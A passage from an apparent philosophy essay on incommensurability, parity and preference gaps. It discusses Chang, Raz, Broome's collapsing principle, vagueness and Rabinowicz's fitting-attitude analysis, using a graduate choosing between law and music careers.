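| Equally good | No | No |
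| On a par | No | Yes |

Lemon sorbet and apple pie are both delicious, one in a sharp, refreshing way and the other in a sweet, comforting way. According to Chang, they differ in tastiness, unlike two identical bowls of sorbet, but the difference does not favour either. Things on a par are in the same neighbourhood of value but have very different kinds of value, as two essays with the same grade can. If two things are incomparable, there is no difference in value between them, not even a difference of zero.

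It is hard to see how a difference can have size but no direction. Chang once compared it to the distance between London and Glasgow, which is 345 miles whichever way one travels. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, finds the analogy flawed because distance belongs to pairs of places, and neither city has more of it than the other, whereas one option can have more goodness than another.

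Carlson instead defines parity using only the relation "better than". In one version of the definition, a and b are on a par if neither is better and there is some c such that

c ≻ a, c is not better than b, and anything better than c is better than b.

Let a be law at £60,000, b be music at £40,000 and c be law at £70,000. Law at £70,000 is better than law at £60,000, but it is not better than music, because both score 70 on the function that gives creative value 30 points. Anything better than law at £70,000 scores more than 70 on both functions, so it is better than music, which scores 50 on one and 70 on the other. By this definition, the two careers are on a par.

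Under this definition, if one option is on a par with another, the second is also on a par with the first, and no option is on a par with itself. Parity is not transitive. Law at £60,000 is on a par with music, and music is on a par with law at £61,000, but law at £61,000 is better than law at £60,000, so the two are not on a par.

Carlson uses a strengthened chaining argument to show that things that meet the definition of parity are comparable, but does not argue that parity exists. Raz could agree that law and music meet the definition and still call them incomparable by rejecting that argument.

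Even if we can define parity in terms of "better than", it may still be a fourth relation, because the definition would only show how parity is connected to the other relations. Chang (2005) makes a similar point in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, replying to the philosopher Joshua Gert, who defines all the relations in terms of which choices would be mistakes. She points out that we could equally define "better than" as "comparable, but not worse, not equally good and not on a par", and no one would conclude from this that being better is not a real relation.

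### Imprecise equality and rough equality

Derek Parfit, whose example of the novelist and the two poets supports the small-improvement test, thought many comparisons are imprecise. One painful ordeal might be exactly 2.3 times as bad as another because it lasts 2.3 times as long. But if two pains differ greatly in both length and intensity, there is no scale for weighing one against the other, and even someone who knew all the facts could not say precisely how they compare. In a passage Andersson quotes, Parfit calls two things imprecisely equally good if neither is better but some third thing could be better or worse than one of them without being better or worse than the other.

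Parfit's imprecise equality sounds very much like parity. To distinguish them, Chang's *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* separates the assumption that we can always measure differences in value in units from the Trichotomy Thesis. On Chang's reading, Parfit rejects only the assumption about units, so imprecise equality is a loose form of equality, while parity requires rejecting both. Chang argues that Parfit should have gone further, because imprecise equality is not really equality. Parfit's own definition supports this, since it allows something to be better than one of two imprecisely equal things without being better than the other, which is impossible if the two are equally good. *On Chang's Account of Parfit's Notion of Imprecise Equality* questions whether Parfit started from precise relations in the way Chang supposes, since Parfit accepted that we can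 usually rank things without comparing the sizes of the differences between them.

James Griffin's "rough equality" is further from parity. Griffin considers two good novelists, one funny but not very insightful and the other insightful but dry. They are hard to compare, and Griffin thought the roughness lies in the values, not in our understanding of them. That could describe a fourth relation, but Andersson reports that Griffin later said explicitly that rough equality is vagueness. If so, the novelists are a borderline case of the ordinary relations, which is one of the explanations Chang wants to exclude.

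### What parity means for completeness

If law and music are on a par and the graduate's attitude matches their value, the graduate neither prefers one career to the other nor is indifferent between them. Preferences can therefore be incomplete even if every pair of options is comparable. Chang concludes in *The Possibility of Parity* that decision theory's list of attitudes is wrong.

A single utility function cannot represent the missing attitude, for the same reason it cannot represent Maya's gap. Gert suggests giving each option a range of numbers and ranking one option above another only if its whole range is higher than the other's. Music would get the range 50 to 70, and law at £60,000 would get the single number 60. Since 60 falls within music's range, neither career ranks above the other, as we want.

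But suppose the musician gets a £1,000 raise. The new range is 51 to 71, which overlaps with the old one, so Gert's rule does not rank music with the raise above music without it. The unanimity rule does, because both functions score music one point higher with the raise. Chang also rejects Gert's rule. Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Value relations* replaces the ranges with sets of rationally permissible preference orderings.

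A defender of completeness might add parity, so that a person has complete preferences if, for any two options, they prefer one, are indifferent, or regard the two as on a par. People might well meet this condition, but meeting it would not give them a single utility function. The traveller with no preference between Bangkok and a range of lotteries would still have no break-even point. An objector who says that people have preference gaps therefore does not need to decide between Raz and Chang. If people's preferences match the value of their options, both views imply that those preferences are incomplete in decision theory's sense.

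### Whether a justified choice needs a comparison

Raz and Chang differ over how a person with such a gap can justify a choice. Chang defends comparativism, the view that a choice between two options is justified only if some positive relation holds between them. *Hard Choices* contrasts two ways of choosing arbitrarily. If two options are equally good, a person can *pick* one after weighing the reasons and finding them equal. If the options are incomparable, the person can only *plump* for one, because there is no overall verdict to follow. Chang thinks that people choose careers and homes as rational agents, and concludes that the options in such cases are comparable.

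That conclusion depends on the claim that nobody can choose rationally between incomparable options, which Raz denies. Suppose a pear and a banana are incomparable as desserts and you want the pear. Raz says that wanting it makes choosing it rational, even though your desire was not among the reasons compared. Chang replies that if your desire matters to the choice, it should have counted in the comparison, and using it again afterwards counts it twice. If it does not matter, she says, relying on it replaces the original choice with a different one.

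The economist Amartya Sen offers a standard of choice that does not require options to be comparable. As Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out, people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging the options. Sen distinguishes optimising from maximising. For a set S of available options,

- x is optimal if x ≽ y for every y in S;
- x is maximal if there is no y in S such that y ≻ x.

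If preferences are complete, the two standards pick out the same options, because an option that nothing beats is at least as good as everything else. If preferences have gaps, the standards can pick out different options. Gray, in *Optimization and Maximization*, gives the example of a person who can save a life, win a sum of money or win a larger sum, and who finds saving the life incommensurable with either prize. No option is optimal, since neither saving the life nor winning the larger prize is at least as good as the other, and the smaller prize is worse than the larger one. But saving the life and winning the larger prize are both maximal, so Sen's standard lets the person choose either and still rules out the mistake of taking the smaller prize.

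Chang does not think that an option's being "not worse" than another is enough to justify choosing it. It may be not worse because we have compared the two and found them on a par, or because no comparison is possible. Chang argues that the choice can be justified only in the first case, because only then have we reached a conclusion through practical reasoning.

Boot replies that the conclusion makes no practical difference, because whether two options are on a par or incomparable, a person may choose either but cannot treat the choice as if it did not matter. Boot also notes that Chang (2005) at one point includes incomparable options among those where either choice is permissible. By Boot's account, Chang, like Raz, now leaves the final decision to the will, through which people can commit themselves to one option.

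Boot seems right about what people may choose. Sen's standard allows the graduate to choose either music or law at £60,000, and rules out law at £59,000 when law at £60,000 is on offer, whether the two careers are on a par or incomparable. If the careers are on a par, the graduate can also say that they compared the two and found neither better, which may be a stronger justification. But someone who saw only the graduate's choice could not tell whether the careers were on a par or incomparable.

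## Excluding ignorance and vagueness as explanations

Raz and Chang disagree about parity, but both accept the judgments behind the small-improvement test, that neither law nor music is the better career and that a small raise does not make law better. Other philosophers reject those judgments. Some think one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the graduate doesn't know which. Others think "better" is vague, so it is indeterminate whether law is better, worse or equally good. On either view the careers are not incommensurable in value, although the graduate may still have a gap in their preferences.

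Ignorance and vagueness are hard to exclude because both predict the same answers to the small-improvement test as incommensurability does. In the graduate's case, if a unit of creative value is worth w points, music at £40,000 scores 40 + w and law at £60,000 scores 60. Law is better if w is below 20, and music is better if w is above 20. If the graduate is ignorant, w has one correct value between 10 and 30, but they don't know what it is. If "better" is vague, nothing determines which value in that range is correct. A £1,000 raise for the lawyer moves the break-even value from 20 to 21, which is well inside the range, so the graduate still cannot call law better.

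### Ignorance of which option is better

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Forrester's 2022 paper *Epistemicism and Commensurability* for the view that apparently incommensurable options are comparable, and only seem incommensurable because our knowledge is limited. With more knowledge we might be able to rank them, and even measure how much better one is, but some of that knowledge may be impossible to get.

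If ordinary ignorance explained people's hesitation, they would stop hesitating once they learned more, and sometimes they do. A graduate who spends a summer in a law firm may discover that they hate it. To exclude ignorance in general, philosophers imagine someone who has all the relevant information and ask whether the difficulty would remain. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, use Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student during the Second World War who had to choose between joining the French resistance in England and staying in France to care for his elderly mother. They think that neither studying the options nor asking friends or experts would reveal whether patriotic duties matter more than duties to a parent. Parfit took the same view of imprecise comparisons.

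Defenders of the ignorance view have good reason not to be persuaded by this thought experiment. If the imagined person knows only the ordinary facts about pay, hours and concerts, they may still not know how much creative value counts, which is what is in dispute. If they also know every fact about value, people who think one career is better will expect them to know which one, and people who think neither is better will expect them to know that, so each side's expectation depends on the view it already holds.

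Some defenders also expect the ignorance to be impossible to remove. Epistemicists about vagueness hold that words such as "bald" have sharp boundaries that nobody can find. On this view, a single hair separates the bald from the rest, but counting hairs will never show where the boundary is. If "better career" works in the same way, even a fully informed expert would be unable to settle the hard cases. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, allows that there may be such precision in baldness, but she doubts that there is always a precise truth about whether one more dollar makes one career better than another, and that "we are too stupid to discover that truth". Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, find such precision no more incredible than the claim that a single cent can make the difference between a good career and one that is not good. Classical logic commits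 us to that claim if removing one cent at a time can turn a good career into one that is not good.

Imagining full information can therefore exclude only the ignorance that more research or reflection would cure.

### Vagueness and the small-improvement test

A vague word has borderline cases. On a common account of vagueness, we can make the word precise in more than one acceptable way, and these ways are called sharpenings. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise indeterminate.

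Here each value of w from 10 to 30 is a sharpening of "better career". Law is better on some sharpenings, music is better on others, and the two are equally good when w is exactly 20. It is definitely true that one of these three relations holds, but not definitely true of any particular one. If "better" is vague in this way, the claim that law is better than music is neither true nor false, whereas if the careers are incommensurable, the claim is false.

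On the vagueness view, the small-improvement test fails because no sharpening makes all its premises true. The premise that neither career is better is true only when w is 20, while the premise that law with the £1,000 raise is still not better than music is true only when w is at least 21. Dorr and colleagues conclude that the premises taken together are definitely false, although no premise is definitely false by itself. People who accept them all have inferred "law is not better" from "law is not definitely better".

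People do something similar with other vague words. They may say of a man with thinning hair that he is not bald, but not *not* bald either, without meaning to contradict themselves. Dorr and colleagues similarly interpret the remark that neither of two comedians is funnier, though they are not equally funny. They also note that writers on incommensurability often hedge. Parfit writes that there are "no precise truths" about which of two ordeals is worse, and Sen that we may be unable to decide which of two distributions is more unequal. This hedging is weak evidence of vagueness, since philosophers hedge about most things, and Parfit explicitly denied that the imprecision he meant came from vague concepts.

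They also suggest that we often use "equally good" loosely. The chair of a hiring committee might say that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would be pedantic to object that the CVs cannot be equal because one would have been slightly better if the candidate had taught one more class. In the same way, people may first compare law and music by a coarse standard, then switch to a finer one when someone mentions a small raise. That could explain why £10 makes no difference to the comparison. It is much less convincing for a raise of £9,000, which few people would ignore by any standard.

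### Broome's collapsing principle

Raz thought that both phenomena exist, and that the indeterminacy comes from the general vagueness of language. In *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?*, published in 1997, John Broome argued that they cannot exist together. His argument relies on what he called the collapsing principle, which applies to any comparative, such as "heavier" or "better":

if it is false that y is more F than x, and not false that x is more F than y, then x is more F than y.

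The principle has some appeal. If y is certainly not ahead of x, while x has some claim to be ahead of y, then x seems to have the advantage.

Most candidate gaps cover only a limited range of options. Carlson (2003) suggests that a very successful career as a stuntman may be clearly better than a very poor one as a philosopher, and vice versa, so that only careers of roughly similar success are incomparable. Broome's argument concerns the edges of this range. Suppose music pays £40,000 and the lawyer's pay rises in small steps, from a salary at which music is better to one at which law is better. Suppose also that law at £60,000 is definitely incommensurable with music. Presumably there is no exact salary at which law becomes better, so suppose it is indeterminate whether law at £70,000 is better than music.

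1. It is false that music is better than law at £70,000. If it were better, it would also be better than law at £60,000, which is a worse career still, and we have supposed that it is not.
2. It is not false that law at £70,000 is better than music, because this is indeterminate.
3. By the collapsing principle, law at £70,000 is better than music.
4. So it is not indeterminate after all, which contradicts the supposition.

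The same reasoning applies to any other salary near the upper edge and, with the careers reversed, to the lower edge. If there is any incommensurability in the series, its edges must be sharp. Broome thinks vagueness is undeniable, so he concludes that there is no incommensurability, only a range of salaries over which it is indeterminate which career is better. The principle does not eliminate this range, because neither "law is better" nor "music is better" is false within it, so the principle's first condition is never met.

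Chang replies that such a series is not always available. She repeats her warning that a small change may introduce a new value, and adds that it may make a career worse as a whole. But modest pay rises seem to produce a suitable series, so the argument still applies to the graduate's case.

The collapsing principle is more vulnerable. Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, calls it dubious, and Elson and Gustafsson have also published counterexamples. Dorr and colleagues share Broome's conclusion but reject the principle because of their own counterexample, in which a sculptor is enlarging a 100-kilogram bronze statue by soldering a 5-kilogram crown onto it. Halfway through the soldering, it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue, and so whether the statue weighs 105 kilograms or 100.

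It is false that the original bronze is heavier than the statue, and not false that the statue is heavier than the bronze, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier. It is also false that the statue is heavier than the bronze and crown together, and not false that the bronze and crown are heavier than the statue, so the principle implies that they are heavier. The statue would then weigh more than 100 kilograms and less than 105, as if only part of the crown belonged to it, but nothing in the story makes that true.

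A defender of Broome can say that the vagueness in this example concerns where the statue ends, not what "heavier" means, and can limit the principle to vagueness in the comparison itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Constantinescu defended the principle or a version of it in 2012, as did Andersson and Herlitz in *A More Plausible Collapsing Principle* in 2018. But this limit is not enough. Suppose that two legal careers differ only in that one comes with a grander title, and that it is indeterminate whether a grander title makes a career better. This vagueness is in "better career" itself, so the limited principle still applies. It is false that the career without the grander title is better, and not false that the career with it is better. The principle then implies that the career with the grander title is better, although we supposed that this was indeterminate.

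Broome's argument therefore does not show that vagueness rules out incommensurability. Law and music could be incommensurable across a range of salaries with vague edges, much as Elson suggests in replying to Chang's chaining argument.

### Simplicity and Chang's reply

Elson and Andersson also argue for the vagueness view on grounds of simplicity. Everyone has to accept that some value words are vague. If this vagueness can explain the hard comparisons, we have no reason to also believe in incommensurability or a fourth relation such as parity. Elson's 2017 paper calls this a "burden-shifting" argument. People who believe in incommensurability must then find something about hard cases that vagueness cannot explain.

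Chang thinks hard cases differ from borderline cases in two ways. One is that we can settle a borderline case by stipulation, but not a hard case. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can decide to call him bald, and nothing remains to be found out. But if someone hesitating between investment banking and interior design declares that banking is better, the question of how the two careers compare is still open.

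Some defenders of the vagueness view explain this by the anxiety that surrounds important decisions. Chang responds with a low-stakes example in which a primary school teacher has to judge which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. The teacher may not care much about the answer, but arbitrarily declaring Timmy's painting more beautiful than Tommy's does not make it so.

Dorr and colleagues doubt that this marks a real difference. A series of careers could alternate between law and music and climb from poor to excellent, even though each career is neither better nor worse than the one before. It doesn't seem right to say at any step that one career is good and its neighbour is not. Yet there must be such a step if the last career is good and the first is not, so "good career" is vague. Dorr and colleagues find it no easier to pick an arbitrary point where good careers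 begin than to declare arbitrarily that one option in a hard choice is better. Chang, by contrast, thinks that drawing a line among similar cases, such as between lives that are good and lives that fall just short, may well be arbitrary.

Stipulation may also leave a question unresolved in clear cases of vagueness. Suppose a hospital offers a treatment to bald patients. Declaring a borderline patient bald settles how to describe them, but not whether they ought to have the treatment. Similarly, a new definition of "better career" might settle a question about words without telling the graduate what to do. Chang's observation is a reason to doubt that hard cases are merely verbal, but it does not rule out vagueness.

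Her other argument concerns sequences of choices. Suppose the graduate turns down law at £60,000 for music, then gives up music for law at £59,000, ending up with a worse career than one they could have had. If "better" is vague, no sharpening supports both choices. Music is at least as good as law at £60,000 only when w is at least 20, while law at £59,000 is at least as good as music only when w is at most 19. Broome concludes that a person who chooses this way "necessarily does something wrong". Chang thinks they may have made no rational mistake, because people are free to change the direction of their lives, even at a cost.

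To support this, Chang imagines an Easy World where one of any two options is always at least as good as the other and everyone immediately sees which. People there would only act on what the facts about value had already settled. Even if they had to work hard to find out which option was better, they would be discovering an answer rather than making one. She takes this to show that hard cases give people room to determine for themselves what they have reason to do. But the thought experiment shows at most that we would lose something valuable in such a world, not that our own world is different. Someone who thinks that "better" is vague can also allow the graduate to take either career at the outset, and object only to the two choices together.

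### Whether comparative words leave room for gaps

Dorr and colleagues offer a different argument against incommensurability, from the logic of comparative words. They defend a principle they call Comparability:

if x and y are each at least as F as themselves, then one of the two is at least as F as the other.

The condition that a thing be as F as itself excludes absurd comparisons, such as one between the height of the Eiffel Tower and that of the square root of two.

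Their evidence comes from inferences that English speakers make without hesitation, such as the inference from "Taylor's paper is not as good as Kyle's" to "Kyle's paper is better". This inference would be a mistake if the papers could be incommensurable, because Taylor's could fail to be as good as Kyle's without Kyle's being better. People do not reason this way about relations that clearly can fail to hold in either direction between two things. A carburettor is not part of a computer, but no one infers that the computer is part of the carburettor.

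An opponent could reply that speakers use "as good as" only when they already assume that the things are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this with the remark that even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, Taylor will get only an A−. The remark sounds perfectly normal even when one paper is better written and the other more accurate, a case where an opponent would suspect incommensurability. If the reply were right, the remark should sound as if it took something doubtful for granted, as "even if Sue stops smoking" does when nobody knows whether Sue smokes.

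They also appeal to a principle called Strong Monotonicity, which implies that if one career is good and another is not, the first is better. Suppose that law at one salary barely counts as a good career, law at £1,000 less narrowly fails to, and music is incommensurable with both. If music is a good career, it is better than law at the lower salary. If it is not, law at the higher salary is better than music. Either way, music is comparable with at least one of them. So no career can be incommensurable with careers on both sides of the line between good and not good. But difficult trade-offs occur near that line as they do elsewhere, and it would be strange if they stopped producing incommensurability just there. The same problem arises at the lines for "very good" and "extremely good".

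The unanimity rule conflicts with this principle if we extend the rule to "good" in the obvious way. Suppose a career counts as good exactly when it scores at least 61 whether creative value is worth 10 points or 30. Law at £61,000 is then good. Music is not, because it scores only 50 on the lower weight. But music scores 70 on the higher weight, so law is not better than music. People who believe in gaps have to accept that a good career is not always better than one that is not good, or find another account of "good".

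Dorr and colleagues report that Gustafsson rejects the principle for "good" because it conflicts with incomparability. Carlson and Risberg's *In defense of value incomparability* (2025) also replies to the arguments based on Strong Monotonicity, and defends the possibility that some things are incomparable in value. The principle sounds like a truism, which is a real reason to keep it. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how confident we are about cases like law and music, and on how far we trust inferences that people normally make about much easier comparisons.

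Dorr and colleagues also take for granted that "at least as good as" is transitive. *Comparative vagueness* (2026), accepted by the journal *Mind*, gives new examples of comparatives that are vague because it is unclear how much of a property makes a difference. It proposes a semantics with thresholds, like that of the graduate who notices only differences of more than 5 points, which avoids some forms of transitivity that would lead to paradox. This does little to help believers in incommensurability, since the small-improvement test also depends on transitivity.

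### What follows for people's preferences

The argument about goal-directedness needs gaps in people's preferences, which can exist even if there are no gaps in value. If one career is better but the graduate does not know which, they might still form a preference by weighing up the possibilities. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) point out in *Consequences of comparability* that a person may prefer an option they do not judge to be better, because it might be much better and is at worst slightly worse. If the graduate thinks that every value of w from 10 to 30 is equally likely, music has an expected score of 60. A graduate who goes by expected scores would be indifferent between music and law at £60,000, and would prefer law if it paid £1,000 more.

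A graduate who still has no preference after the raise is not handling their ignorance this way, perhaps because they cannot assign probabilities to the possible values of w. They then have a gap in their preferences as well as ignorance about value, and the gap may last as long as the ignorance does. A lasting gap is more likely if no inquiry could ever reveal which career is better, as some epistemicists would expect.

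The graduate's preferences may also be vague. Perhaps nothing about them determines whether creative value is worth 10 points to the graduate, 30, or something in between. Every way of making these preferences precise gives a complete ranking, so the graduate definitely has one, but no particular ranking is definitely theirs. A definition of goal-directedness that requires a determinate complete ranking therefore still excludes them. A definition that requires only that some complete ranking exist would include them, but would leave open whether they rank law above music.

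Premise 2 would be false if Dorr and colleagues were right that everyone, even someone irrational, has complete preferences. They argue that to prefer tea to coffee is to like tea more than coffee, which is how Finnish speakers usually express preference. "Like more" is a comparative, so by Comparability anyone with some preferences about each of two options prefers one or is indifferent. On their view, when we seem to have no preference, we have one that we cannot detect. The same reasoning implies that nobody's preferences can be intransitive, which most decision theorists would deny.

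But Dorr and colleagues accept that a person can be disposed to choose a higher salary over a lower one in the same career without being disposed to choose either over a different career, or the different career over either. Even if they are right about the word "prefer", an objector can restate premise 2 in terms of these dispositions, as long as the definition under attack is also about what agents are disposed to choose. Dorr and colleagues reply that dispositions come in degrees, so a theory of preference based on them could count people as preferring whichever option they are *more* disposed to choose. Such a theory would remove the gap in the person's preferences, but it would also count a graduate who would choose law 51 times out of 100 as preferring it.

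## Whether a gap in value is a lasting gap in preference

Raz's and Chang's conclusions about choices like the one between law at £60,000 and music at £40,000 are about the careers and the reasons for choosing them. They don't settle which career a particular graduate prefers. Chang distinguishes how two things compare in value from how a person should respond to them. Raz's diner, for example, wants the pear even though it is incomparable with the banana.

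Value and preference are closest when what matters is the person's own experience. In *Hard Choices*, Chang asks whether lemon sorbet or apple pie tastes better to you right now. You are the authority on that, so if you find that neither does, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Whipped cream improves the pie, but the pie may still not taste better to you than the sorbet. Chang says the same about choosing between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year, where you are the authority on which hurts more. In these cases, a gap in value is almost a gap in the person's attitudes. But you could find neither dessert tastier and still want the pie, perhaps because you had sorbet yesterday.

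We can infer a gap in preference from a gap in value only with a further premise about how people's preferences follow value. One influential analysis of parity implies that a person can respond perfectly well to a gap in value without having a gap in their preferences.

### Parity as permission to prefer either

According to fitting-attitude analyses of value, a thing is good if it is fitting to favour it, and one thing is better than another if it is fitting to prefer it. Joshua Gert's contribution was to point out that a preference can be fitting in a strong sense, where a rational person must have it, or in a weak sense, where a rational person may have it. Rabinowicz (2008) uses the two senses to define the relations of value:

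- x is better than y if a rational person must prefer x to y.
- x and y are equally good if a rational person must be indifferent between them.
- x and y are on a par if a rational person may prefer x to y and may also prefer y to x.
- x and y are incomparable if a rational person must neither prefer one to the other nor be indifferent.

If law and music are on a par in this sense, two rational graduates with the same information can have opposite preferences. Suppose it is reasonable to value a unit of creative value at anything from 10 to 30 points. A graduate who gives it 15 scores music at 55 and prefers law, which scores 60, while a graduate who gives it 25 scores music at 65 and prefers music. Each has a complete ranking. The second graduate, for example, is indifferent when law pays £65,000 and prefers law at £66,000.

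Law at £60,000 is still not better than music, because some reasonable rankings put music first even after a raise of £1,000. So the small-improvement test shows a gap in the value of the careers, although neither graduate has a gap in their preferences. Here the unanimity rule describes many reasonable people with one utility function each, though it can also describe one person with several.

Rabinowicz allows that a rational person's preferences may sometimes have gaps, even between options that are on a par. But on his analysis, a gap is required only when the options are incomparable, and he is unsure whether this ever occurs between things that it makes sense to compare. The most promising cases are tragic dilemmas like the one in *Sophie's Choice*, where a mother must choose which of her children will live. It may be impermissible for her to prefer saving either child or to be indifferent.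 Even then, Rabinowicz wonders whether the prohibition is moral rather than rational.

The analysis works only if a person can prefer music without judging it to be better. If preferring music included that judgment, anyone who preferred it when the careers were on a par would be mistaken, so the preference could hardly be permissible. In *Value Relations Revisited* (2012), Rabinowicz responds to several objections by treating a preference as a difference in degree between two separate attitudes of favouring. On this account, a graduate can favour music more than law without having an opinion about which is better.

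Chang objects to Gert's version on different grounds. If "better" means "to be chosen, on pain of making a mistake", then saying that someone may reasonably settle for an option that is worse but good enough is a contradiction. Rabinowicz discusses Michael Slote's example of a hotel manager who gives an impoverished family an ordinary room instead of the presidential suite. He replies that the suite is better as accommodation, but the room may be just as good as a shelter, which is what matters to the manager. Even if this reply doesn't cover every case, Chang's objection doesn't help anyone who wants to infer gaps in preference from gaps in value, because if she is right, the connection between value and preference is even looser than Gert supposed.

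### Gustafsson's case for a fourth attitude

Johan Gustafsson argued in 2013 that every value relation has a corresponding preference relation. Rossi (2014) sets out the argument in detail in *Sur la symétrie présumée entre valeurs et préférences*. "Better" corresponds to preferring, and "equally good" to being indifferent. Parity could lack a counterpart only if some argument for parity did not work equally well for preferences, and Gustafsson finds no such argument.

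We can restate the small-improvement argument to conclude that a graduate is not required to prefer law, to prefer music or to be indifferent, and the chaining argument to conclude that the graduate is required not to merely lack a preference. If Chang's arguments establish a fourth relation of value, the restated arguments seem to establish a fourth attitude, which Gustafsson calls preferential parity. On this view, two things are on a par when a rational person must hold them in preferential parity. Gustafsson takes no side on whether parity exists, and argues only that if it exists for value, it also exists for preference. *An Extended Framework for Preference Relations* (Gustafsson 2011) had already developed a formal framework for relations that can hold when a person neither prefers one option nor is indifferent.

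If Gustafsson is right, a graduate who responds correctly to two careers on a par has a gap in decision theory's sense.

Rossi objects that the argument depends on what preferences are. If preferring music is simply judging it to be better, then holding the careers in preferential parity is simply judging them to be on a par, and the symmetry follows immediately. But then, on Gustafsson's analysis, two things are on a par when we must judge them to be on a par, which does not explain what parity is. This circularity is a problem for philosophers who want to explain value in terms of attitudes. It matters much less to the question of whether people have gaps, because a graduate who judges the careers to be on a par does have a gap in their judgments.

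The argument about goal-directedness runs into difficulty if preferences are something else, such as dispositions to choose, because a graduate can judge the careers to be on a par and still be firmly disposed to choose music. In *Value and Preference Relations*, Rossi (2016) argues that Gustafsson must either give up the symmetry or leave no room for several permissible preferences between the same two things. The second option is hard to accept, because it implies that a graduate who simply wanted to be a musician would be making a mistake. Gustafsson's argument makes it plausible that if gaps in value are intelligible, gaps in preference are too, but whether someone who faces a gap in value also has a gap in preference depends on the person.

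### Three graduates

Alice, Ben and Carla each have both offers, law at £60,000 and music at £40,000. They know the same facts about the careers, and all three think that neither is better and that the two are not equally good.

Alice wants to be a musician. She says she would miss the creative work, but admits that someone else could reasonably care about it less. She would turn down a law job at £61,000 too, but would accept it at £70,000.

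Ben does not want either career more than the other, and another £1,000 from the law firm makes no difference. Both offers expire on Friday, so he accepts the music offer because its letter is on top of the pile.

Carla is in the same position as Ben until Thursday evening, when she commits herself to music. From then on she wants to be a musician, and the extra £1,000 does not tempt her.

| | Preference before choosing | Preference after choosing music | When there is a gap |
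|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Music | Music | Never |
| Ben | None | None | Before and after |
| Carla | None until Thursday | Music | Until she commits |

In the table, a preference is a disposition to choose or a stronger attitude of favouring. If a preference is a judgment that one option is more desirable, Alice may have a gap in preference as well as in value, because she feels more drawn to music but judges neither career more desirable. An objector can therefore use people like Alice against a definition of goal-directedness that requires complete judgments, but not against one that requires complete dispositions to choose.

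Alice's firm preference here also doesn't show that she has a complete ranking. She may give creative value a range of 22 to 28 points rather than an exact weight. Music then scores at least 62, so she prefers it to law at £60,000, but her preferences have a gap when law pays between £62,000 and £68,000.

Ben fits Rabinowicz's description of someone with a gap. Such a person typically feels a conflict, sees reasons on each side, and chooses without having balanced them, whereas an indifferent person chooses smoothly. John Broome pressed Rabinowicz on whether someone with a gap really lacks a disposition, since whatever Ben does, something in him must have disposed him to do it. Rabinowicz answers that the disposition relevant to preference is a disposition to make a deliberate and reasoned choice. Ben's habit of starting at the top of the pile is not a disposition of that kind.

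Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, suggests that people become like Ben when they believe several utility functions are reasonable ways to decide and reach no overall judgment where those functions conflict. Alice also believes that several weights are reasonable, but she has her own weight, or at least her own narrow range of weights. So believing that other people could reasonably choose differently is not enough to produce a gap in preference.

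Mandler points out that such people will give up some of one good only for a large amount of another. If Ben takes both 10 and 30 points to be reasonable weights, he would clearly gain from selling a unit of creative value only if he got more than £30,000 for it, and from buying one only if he paid less than £10,000. Someone with a single weight of 25 would buy or sell at the same price, £25,000.

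### Four tests of a stable gap

Carla's gap was real, but it had closed by Friday. To decide whether people have *stable* gaps, we have to say what a gap must survive. There are four candidates:

1. **Being asked again.** The person still has no preference on another day, or when someone words the question differently.
2. **More information.** The person still has none after learning more about the options, for example by spending a month in a law firm.
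3. **Deliberation.** The person still has none after thinking carefully about how much pay and creative work matter to them.
4. **The choice itself.** The person still has none after taking one of the options.

A gap in someone's preferences between two careers may have been a lapse of attention if it disappears when they are asked again. If it disappears once they learn what hours lawyers work, they probably already had the attitudes needed to rank the careers but lacked a fact that mattered to them.

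Deliberation is harder to interpret, because it can create a preference as well as uncover one. Suppose Ben would end up preferring law if he thought about money first, and music if he thought about creative work first, although he would consider the same facts either way. Then he had no hidden ranking to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of incompleteness multiply resolvable. Ben's gap would fail the test of deliberation, because he would end up with a preference, but it would have been genuine until then.

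Deliberation also has no natural end, so a defender of completeness can always say that another week of thought would have settled the matter for Ben. That is possible, but it gives us no reason to believe that he has a ranking now, particularly if nobody can say which career he would then prefer. If the gap remains after as much thought as a sensible person would give the decision, it has passed any version of the test that we could actually apply.

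Ben might well pass the tests of repetition, information and deliberation. Making the choice is more likely to end a gap in preference, because people do eventually choose careers, and many come to want the one they chose.

### What choosing does to the gap

Chang has an account of what happens to Carla on Thursday evening. In Chang's account, some reasons are *given* reasons, which come from facts such as a career's pay. Others are *will-based* reasons, which we create by committing ourselves to something, as people do to a partner or a cause. When the given reasons for the options are on a par, a person can commit to a feature of one option, and may then have most reason to choose it. Given reasons limit which reasons commitment can create, so nobody can give themselves a reason to murder by committing to it.

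Chang argues in three steps that if commitments change our reasons, they do so by creating them. First, a person who makes a commitment wills something to be a reason, so committing is not just a kind of believing, desiring or intending. Second, willing this presupposes that it can succeed, much as stipulating a word's meaning presupposes that the word can get its meaning that way. Third, it is implausible that some principle independent of the will gives people a reason whenever they perform an act that presupposes they can create one.

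A critic can reply that an activity may presuppose success and still always fail, as casting spells does. Even then, Carla would have no gap in preference from Thursday evening onwards, because she wants to be a musician whether her commitment created a new reason or only a new desire.

Carla's commitment may close less of the gap than it seems to. Suppose it adds 15 points to music however she weighs creative value. Music, which scored between 50 and 70, now scores between 65 and 85. Carla now prefers it to law at £60,000, but she will again have no preference if the law firm raises its offer to between £65,000 and £85,000. The gap has moved but is as wide as before. Chang accepts that given and will-based reasons can together be on a par, and says that the person can then commit again. Carla would close the gap completely only if she settled on a single weight for creative value.

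Commitments are also easy to undo because, unlike promises, they depend entirely on the person's own will. Chang says that someone can withdraw one a moment later if they have second thoughts. People can also *drift* into an option without committing to it, because it is safe or will please their parents, and Chang counts this as a rational response to parity too. Ben drifted into music, so his choice gave him no will-based reason to prefer it.

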